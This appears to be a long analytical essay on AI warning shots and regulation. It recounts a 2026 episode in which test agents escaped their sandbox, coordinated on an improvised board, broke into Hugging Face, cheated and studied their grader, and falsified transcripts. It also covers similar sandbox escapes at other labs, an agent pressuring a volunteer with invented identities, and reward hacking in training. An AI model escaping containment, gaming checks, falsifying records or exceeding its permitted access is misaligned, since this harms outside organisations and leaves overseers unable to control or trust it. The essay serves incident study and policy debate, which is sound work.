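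Cautious customers see a model only after its developer has released it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research study, argues that some of the gravest risks may arise before then. The most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, where they may have fewer safeguards and wider access than the public versions. A laboratory might unknowingly use a scheming model for AI research, or even safety research, and the model could gain resources and influence its successors without anyone noticing.

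Stix and colleagues also expect commercial pressure to make this worse. If a model can do the work of scarce AI researchers, its developer may gain more by keeping it than by selling it to competitors. Some models might be used only inside a laboratory, in which case customers would learn nothing from them. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the public knows very little about how laboratories use their models internally. That uncertainty weakens their forecast, but it is also why they want developers to test for scheming before internal use and share the results with selected government agencies.

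METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made a similar case in January 2025. A test just before release may come too late for an AI model, which can do harm during training or internal use, or if someone steals it. Crash tests suit cars because the main danger is to the people who use them. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 fits that argument because it began in an internal test.

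The AI Futures post goes further and advises against delaying public release for the sake of safety unless the laboratory also slows development and internal use. In its scenario, a laboratory uses a model to automate AI research, and the model helps to build a more capable successor. If the first model is misaligned, the successor probably will be too. By the time the public gets access to an AI that could take over, the laboratory has already made the decisive mistake. Keeping each model from the public would not correct that mistake, and would leave outside researchers, businesses and politicians less able to see what was coming.

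This is a different kind of delay from a customer's slow purchase, although both look like caution:

| What slows down | Effect on the internal-public gap | Who gains experience in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| One company's purchase | None | Other customers and outside researchers |
| Public release alone | Widens it, if development continues | The laboratory and any partners it chooses |
| Release, development and internal use together | Little or none | Everyone, using the models they already have |

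If the retailer waits a year, others can still buy the model and study it. If thousands of companies wait, the laboratory may have less revenue to spend on the next model, although investors can make up the difference. Every customer has to wait if the laboratory delays the release. The AI Futures post describes access for a few chosen partners as a poor substitute for a general release, because most of society would still not see what the model can do.

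The post acknowledges several advantages of delayed release. Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, since criminals have to wait too. AI Frontiers calls the period before release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get it. Release also lets competitors use a model for their own AI research or train their models on its outputs, which the post describes as plausibly the biggest drawback of its advice. The post's conclusion is tentative.

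The post also raises the concern that laws such as California's SB 53 may widen the gap by putting requirements on public release. That concern is reasonable, but Maheshwari and colleagues point out that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice also require developers to plan for and report on risks from internal use, and these duties can apply before a developer has any customers.

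### Attackers and slow defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a reason to expect less from slow adoption. They still believe AI will affect jobs slowly, but they grant that an attacker can use it to do harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital spends a year deciding whether to use AI to find weaknesses in its own network. Slow adoption then endangers the hospital, because the attacker has a model with a horizon about ten times as long.

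Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They note that automated tools for finding software faults outperformed people years ago and were free for anyone to use. Defenders adopted them and benefited from better access to their own systems, although for a period in the early internet teenagers could bring down major websites. They want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, rewards for reporting faults in more than just technology companies' products, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

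They also argue that restricting access to models gains only a few months, because freely downloadable models are not far behind the best ones. The AI Futures post treats a few months as much more important. The two sides disagree partly about what could happen in that time. Four months is a short time for a hospital to repair its network, but if a laboratory's researchers really work ten times as fast as before, they could do more than three years' worth of work in the same period.

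The usual obstacles to diffusion are also much weaker inside an AI laboratory. Its staff build their own tools, no purchasing department has to approve them, and much of the work is programming, where a computer can check the result. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow organisations may be right about insurers and hospitals but still be a poor guide to AI laboratories.

### When slow adoption buys useful time

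A lesson is useful only if it comes before the fault becomes dangerous. Suppose that an agent's habit of falsifying records becomes dangerous in a laboratory once models can do a month's work without help. Going from a week's work to a month's takes two doublings. Those would take 14 months at the old pace of seven months per doubling, so a lesson that takes a year to learn would come in time. At 3.6 months per doubling, they would take about seven months, and the lesson would be five months late. If the laboratory's internal models are already four months ahead, the lesson would be about nine months late.

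Some benefits of slow adoption don't depend on this deadline. A company that hasn't given an agent access to its customer database can't lose the database to that agent, whether or not anyone learns anything. Lessons about permissions, backups and approval steps also stay useful for years, because they concern the systems around the model. PocketOS's loss is still a good reason to store backups separately, even though Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's best model.

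Companies can learn more about the model itself if some start before others. Suppose three of the thirty firms with the same refund agent start six months before the rest. Together they handle 600 requests a week, so within five weeks they have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure. If they report it, the other 27 can fix the problem before they begin, and so benefit from waiting. If all thirty wait six months, they begin with no more experience than they have now, and the laboratory has gone through almost two more doublings.

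A company can also be strict about permissions and still try new models quickly. The retailer could approve a set of limits once and then let any new model work within them. Suppose this cuts review, purchase and installation from five months to one, and the thirty firms pool their records, so that they collect 3,000 requests in half a week. The lag then falls from 12 months to less than five, and the factor from 10 to about 2.4, even though the agent has no more power than before. However, each new model needs a fresh record, and some will break software that worked with the old one.

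Slow enterprise adoption gives no warning if a laboratory relies on a model for AI research before any customer has tried it. The AI Futures post suggests that a model nearly or fully able to automate AI research be released publicly before it is used for that research. More generally, the post favours testing models in lower-stakes settings first. Small failures in customers' use of the model could then warn the laboratory before the model helped to build its successor.

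If the laboratory relied on the retailer alone, it would have to wait 15 weeks to find a one-in-1,000 failure, which would set it back by almost a full doubling. With 3,000 similar firms, even a one-in-100,000 failure would probably appear within days, and most of the wait would be for people to notice, investigate and report it. A short delay could yield a lot of evidence about ordinary faults, but very little about a model that handles refunds well and still behaves badly when doing research. Competitors would have the model during the same weeks, so a laboratory is unlikely to wait unless the law makes its rivals wait too.

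## Examining the failures that happen inside laboratories

A laboratory that waits for customers' reports can learn only about the models those customers use. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no customer, however cautious, could have exposed its faults beforehand.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

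The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research model and the other 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public.

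The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, during training. OpenAI has published a timeline, and its technical report adds what staff knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another, then reach the internet | One internal team, in late May |
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym set off a security alert | On-call staff, who advise that the run need not stop |
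| 4 and 5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocks out a shared internal service | The security team, which repairs and rebuilds it |
| 7 and 8 July | Testing resumes, and agents regain contact with one another and the internet | Nobody at OpenAI until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who is behind it | The public |
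| 19 July | Agents take control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security team |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible | The public |

Roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and copied four private code repositories. Many recognised that this was unethical and outside their task. A few refused, but more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it.

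According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already obtained their answers by cheating, but thought the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers they had reached the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack and could have passed days earlier with the answers they had.

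Hugging Face's openness about the attack helped to identify the culprit. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the attack, and that nobody yet knew which model it used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. After OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the two companies compared the credentials they had found and realised they were probably investigating the same event.

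Hugging Face wanted to use AI in the investigation to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used a freely downloadable model instead.

### Why the early signs did not stop the tests

People at OpenAI noticed the problem more than six weeks before the break-in, but the information did not reach those who could have acted on it. The process of turning a small failure into a useful lesson broke down at the third step, telling others, within a single company.

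The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed chance. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to agents that were exchanging messages through a shared service during a test. Eight days later, after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. They treated the outage as a security fault, and their team closed the known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. These were reasonable repairs to the server, but they didn't address the agents' habit of looking for ways out, and the agents found new ones within two days of the restart.

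OpenAI's partial explanation is that agents' misbehaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer may see a compromised server where a researcher sees ordinary cheating on a test, and neither may think it serious enough to stop work. The company is now writing rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart, so these were probably unclear before. An outage also looks like an inconvenience, and airlines likewise failed to improve after near misses that carried no clear sign of serious danger.

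Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contained little self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture. That criticism is fair, because the report covers the agents' actions almost minute by minute in places but does not explain why staff let the June run continue. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responded.

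### Missing safeguards and rewarded cheating

Customers use OpenAI's models with several protections that the July tests lacked. The model has standing instructions to stay within bounds, classifiers block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. The instructions and the production software caused the 100-fold reduction that OpenAI measured after the incident.

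OpenAI also had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

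The agents had practised some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it, and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI had also trained its models to work in teams through an official messaging tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool improvised their own channels, and the more serious uses of those channels became more frequent as training continued.

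Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to cheat. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Each unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one of the other 700.

A customer could have discovered part of this. The accounts agent invented purchase orders because it could not honestly report that every invoice matched, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack, was already on sale. But an accounts office does not run tens of thousands of agents at once, leave some of them working for days, or give them far more reasoning time than the commercial product allows. Cautious adoption might have revealed that agents could cheat when they cannot honestly complete a task, but not what hundreds of cheating agents could achieve together.

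OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It is also training models to stop, or ask for clarification, when a task is broken. These changes address the causes OpenAI has identified, though it is too early to know whether staff will keep following the 30-minute rule through a busy month and a run of false alarms.

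Some outsiders took the event less seriously. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the event's implications. The columnist disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

### The independent investigation

Other AI executives soon pressed for details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report without saying when it would appear. The company published it on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood released theirs.

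The two accounts agree on most of the events but differ in emphasis. OpenAI describes agents looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed to be motivated more by learning how to trick the scorer than by finding answers. That motive is more worrying, because a system that studies how people check its work could use what it learns to hide other things.

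They also differ on whether agents succeeded in altering records. OpenAI's technical report says that no attempt to alter the record of an agent's actions affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they received, although every case they caught was a small and obvious test. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors see different logs from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received. The falsified transcripts are a serious warning to anyone who relies on transcripts to investigate an incident.

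The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, answered seven agreed questions and could not run the research model. Their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled the response. It also excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, so OpenAI's description of it as a rare combination of circumstances remains untested. Only OpenAI has investigated why its staff let the tests continue.

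The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. Some agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model misled them. They caught several of its errors and expect that others remain.

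*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was only partly independent of OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, marked the important redactions and published findings that embarrassed the company. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and did remove some about how it had trained and used the research model. It also controlled future access, which gives investigators who hope to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism. A commenter on the LessWrong copy went too far in arguing that these two powers meant the report was not independent in any sense.

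### What other developers found

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. A misconfiguration had left a supposedly closed test connected to the internet. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the access.

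Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test. The testing contractor, Irregular, had accidentally left internet access open, and said this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed.

On 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused.

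The security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reached the internet during a test and copied the answer from a public website. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) and Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) both note that the model attacked no one. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, AISI, which supplies the testing software, disputed the firm's account and said users were responsible for configuring the software.

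Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found all three incidents by the following day. Nobody had noticed the earliest for about three months. Anthropic's search is the best evidence in the episode that one organisation can learn from another's public failure. The Meta case also shows how one contractor's mistake can affect two laboratories that appear to be running separate tests.

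Outsiders could study Kimi K3 because anyone can download it. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the July tests on the research model, and Wijk and colleagues were told that OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use it either.

### Obedience or loss of control

Anthropic first said that its models "did what their evaluation asked". It had told them to break into a target and said they had no internet access, so they mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. On this view, the main failure was a badly configured test. Irregular took a similar position on the Meta case, denying that it involved an escape or any sophisticated action.

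The details only partly support this. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task as faults in the models, in addition to the operational failure.

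Obedience explains even less of what happened at OpenAI. Each agent had instructions to use one particular weakness in its assigned target, but agents discussed at length how to get round that restriction. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI had lost control for at least eleven days, because it neither directed the agents nor knew what they were doing. It started to shut down the tests within six hours of the alert on 19 July, but did not find the last running version from the research model's family until 29 July.

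The agents were trying to get a passing score, and some began seeking access and information because these might help the group get one. None of this establishes that they sought power for its own sake, but a model can be out of its developer's control even while doing what its training rewarded.

Anthropic tested that connection by training a model on 80 of its real training tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked mock versions of other companies' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The researchers chose the flawed tasks deliberately, so the experiment cannot show how much cheating in training contributed to the real incidents. It does support treating small cheats in training as early warnings.

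Anthropic had sometimes done that. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff let the June run continue.

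### What outsiders can see

Customers can use some of these lessons straight away. A company with several agents can check whether they share a folder or service where they could leave one another messages. It can give each agent an acceptable way to report that a task is impossible, and decide in advance who may switch the agents off.

Outsiders need more than a laboratory's own account of events to judge its conduct. OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the July incident under American state law, and it chose what to publish. Anthropic at first promised only one transcript from its three incidents, to protect the organisations affected, and said it would work to release more later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and give outside experts broad access after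 the worst ones, including the ability to run the models and study their training data, neither of which the August investigation included.

Regular disclosure about internal use could help before an incident occurs. The public learned of OpenAI's research model only because it had attacked someone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly rather than tied to product releases, but it could publish only the non-public facts that the companies approved.

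The scope of such disclosure matters as much as its frequency. OpenAI and Anthropic were both watching their employees' coding agents more closely than the tests in which things went wrong, so a report limited to employees' use of AI would have described the better-guarded part of each company. It would be more useful for laboratories to publish roughly how many agents they run in training and testing, how long the agents run, and which safeguards are off. In a letter to Meta after its August disclosure, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about this area, including how the company authorises weaker safeguards for tests.

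METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report shows why access matters. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a customer who read only the published report would have been too reassured.

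Both companies have since let evaluators inside. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | Three people for six days, seven questions | Could redact non-public information |
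| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people with access like an employee's | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Each works within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners have the legal authority of a government regulator, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by agreement. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Even a narrow redaction can remove the most important part, as when Anthropic withheld the most informative evidence of how fast its research was accelerating.

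An evaluator inside OpenAI in late May might have seen the same messages as the internal team and alerted people outside it. The evaluator's scope would have had to include training runs, and someone would have needed time to look. Six people cannot read everything that tens of thousands of agents write, so they will depend on AI to choose what they read and on the company to show them where to use it.

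## Turning warnings into rules

A warning changes a rule only if someone with the power to change it decides to. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that this usually takes three things at once: people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable remedy ready, and the politics favour action. The retailer had all three within a week. The manager saw that £480 was wrong for a £48 kettle, the remedy was obvious, and nobody else had to agree to it, whereas a government can fail at any of the three.

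### Deciding what counts as a warning

People first have to agree that an event was a warning. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible happens in one, so anybody who doubts the danger can call it a minor bug. Branwen's example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened some of its users in early 2023. It couldn't carry out the threats, so people found them funny. Microsoft patched the chatbot, and the public got used to it. Branwen expects AI's first attempts at deception to look just as clumsy. Promising to worry after a warning shot therefore doesn't commit a person to responding to any particular event, because that person still decides which events count.

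California's governor changed course in 2026 after AI agents broke out of laboratory tests, so Branwen goes too far in concluding that there will be no warning shots at all. But the events alone did not settle the argument. OpenAI called its agents' break-in at Hugging Face a warning shot, while Anthropic first said that its own models had followed the instructions in their test.

One way out of the circle is to decide in advance which events will count as warnings. The retailer could make it a rule now that any attempt to get around the payment block suspends the agent until someone has investigated. Legislators can do the same when they define a reportable incident. California tried this in SB 53, its law on frontier developers, but an act of deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. People must therefore still settle the disputed question of what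 the act demonstrates before they can tell whether it is reportable.

Some researchers who want governments to halt AI development have proposed eight tests of whether a warning would succeed:

- The event is likely to happen.
- It happens early enough for people to respond.
- It makes a strong impression.
- It is sudden, so that people don't get used to it by degrees.
- It surprises people who had dismissed the danger.
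- People blame AI for it.
- It turns them against further AI development instead of making them want more.
- A response is ready, with well-placed people to promote it.

On this view, damage alone is not enough to produce new rules. If criminals started a pandemic with AI's help, investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and governments would probably use AI to develop a vaccine. Technical sophistication matters less than disruption to daily life. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline did not reach the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping fuel, American drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

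The PocketOS deletion passes some of these tests. It was sudden, and an AI agent clearly caused it, but the natural response was to store backups somewhere else. The Hugging Face break-in does better because it surprised many people and nobody could blame a careless customer, but it is weaker on impression because no one was hurt.

The tests suit a halt, the response their proposers want. A warning doesn't have to do as much to bring about a smaller change. For example, people can support a confirmation step before an agent deletes a database without turning against AI. The proposers conclude that a successful warning may well never come and that governments should act without one.

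### Nuclear accidents, the ozone layer and COVID-19

Earlier warnings led to very different international results, depending heavily on what was already in place.

| Event | What already existed | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | An international nuclear agency, but the harm stayed inside the United States | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews from 1982 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The same agency, with the Soviet Union as a member | Two binding conventions within five months |
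| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | UN negotiations and substitutes for the harmful chemicals | A binding treaty in 1987 |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | The World Health Organization and earlier health rules | A treaty text in 2025, without the United States or direct powers of enforcement |

The Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe, and once Swedish workers had detected the fallout, its source was never in serious doubt. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already employed nuclear experts and people who could draft treaties, and both sides in the Cold War belonged to it, so governments did not first have to agree on who should call a meeting.

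The groundwork for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty, began more than a decade earlier. Chemists proposed in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. By the time scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, DuPont, a leading opponent of regulation, was developing substitutes it could sell, which gave it a reason to support a ban. COVID-19 did far more harm than the ozone hole, but governments disputed where the virus came from, competed for vaccines and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement.

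These cases suggest that five conditions help turn a warning into rules: an existing institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible political interests and a ready solution. Four events cannot prove this pattern, especially when the conditions come from those same events. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan, possibly because the 1986 conventions had already filled the most obvious gaps.

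Three Mile Island is the most encouraging case for advocates of small warnings. The accident released very little radiation and led to no treaty, but within nine months the American nuclear industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors compared plants and put pressure on the worst. Seven years later, the larger accident at Chernobyl gave operators elsewhere a motive to adopt this remedy, and they used the institute as the model for a worldwide association.

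AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and blame is harder to assign when a model, a software tool and a customer's settings all contribute to a failure.

### How robotaxis taught their regulators

Self-driving cars are the best American example of a regulator learning from limited deployment. Robotaxi companies started with small fleets in a few cities, and public authorities had two useful powers before anything went badly wrong.

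The first was crash reporting. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, which NHTSA extended to five days in 2025. The second was California's permit system. A company needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without a driver, and the DMV can suspend the permit if the cars are unsafe or the company misrepresents their safety.

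The DMV used its power gradually against Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet there, and Cruise agreed. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her, then stopped. The car then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) trapped underneath.

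Cruise showed officials a video of the crash. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix the software. It later admitted in a criminal case that it had given NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

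The car's error was a lesson about software, and the false report showed the risk of relying on a company's own account. The DMV might have taken much longer to learn about that risk if no other agency had been asking questions.

The same system has dealt with a series of smaller failures at Waymo, Google's sister company. In February 2024 Waymo recalled 444 cars after two of them, minutes apart, hit the same pickup truck as it was being towed at an odd angle. Both had misjudged the truck's path, and one software update removed the shared fault from the whole fleet. Waymo issued further recalls after a car hit a telephone pole and others ran into gates and chains.

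In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. No child had been hurt, but cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded the near misses. The school district reported more violations after Waymo had updated its software, and in January 2026 federal accident investigators opened their own inquiry. That month a Waymo car also struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA began an investigation. The failures continued, but regulators could at least tell that the software update had not fixed the problem.

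Waymo's overall record is good. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Serious crashes are rare, so the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 39 to 99 per cent. The company did the analysis itself, but outsiders can check much of it against public crash reports.

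Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, too few to show that its death rate is lower than the national one. Americans die in road crashes at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was lower.

Office agents lack most of what made these lessons possible.

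| | Robotaxis | Office agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Crashes happen in public and leave damage | A wrong refund may appear only in the company's records |
| Authority | The state can suspend a permit | Companies normally need no permit |
| Amount of use | Companies count miles | Companies need not publish the number of tasks |
| Responsibility | One company usually controls the software and the fleet | The model, the tool and the storage may come from three companies |
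| Comparison | Governments record human crash rates | Few employers know how often their clerks make mistakes |

NHTSA's crash reports do not include the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Those figures come from reports to California and from what companies publish. For office agents, regular counts of both failures and tasks would let a regulator require the responsible supplier to fix problems without having to approve every refund.

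Robotaxis are also easier to regulate in one respect, because traffic regulators have had to worry about companies hiding crashes but not about cars that drive well only when observed.

### California after the July break-in

California already had a reporting law, SB 53, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the incident below the law's threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of an earlier, tougher bill.

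OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. It was the first big laboratory to do so, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information.

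The Hugging Face attack fits that definition, but the earlier signs (the agents' notes, the June alert and the July outage) fit it poorly because they mainly concerned OpenAI's own systems. A state that received reports only under this definition might have heard about the attack but not about the weeks in which OpenAI could have prevented it.

Newsom responded in September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated 18 September, cites AI agents that defeated their developers' security and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It also cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons. Newsom asked officials for advice by 16 November on four changes:

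- putting independent verifiers inside the largest laboratories
- having outsiders check the safety documents that developers file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover loss of control, including the recent cases

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed two years before. He had rejected a kill switch when the danger was hypothetical and reconsidered it after a real incident and growing public alarm, which is how supporters of warning shots expect them to work. But the order only asked for advice, and *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) notes that it did not yet require a shutoff.

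The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state set minimum safety standards, with independent testing both during training and after release. Companies would report more kinds of incident, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input, though the report advised against imposing that cap immediately. On its campaign page *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety*, AI Special Session objects that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late.

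None of this has yet changed what a laboratory must report. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by 1 December four legislators had drafted bills based on the recommendations. Newsom planned another executive order to help state agencies prepare for laws that had not yet passed. A new legislature takes office on 7 December, and the decision to call a special session will probably fall to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, who has promised "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". OpenAI's proposed amendment is now part of a larger package that has not become law.

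California enacted two related laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for approving organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, well before the break-in, so the incidents cannot have prompted the bills, though they may have made them easier to sign. That fits Kingdon's account, in which a crisis helps advance remedies that people have already prepared.

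### Proposals in Washington and London

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Despite the suggestive timing, the letter may not have been a response to the incident, since it was about the speed of AI research and collecting that many signatures may have taken more than a week.

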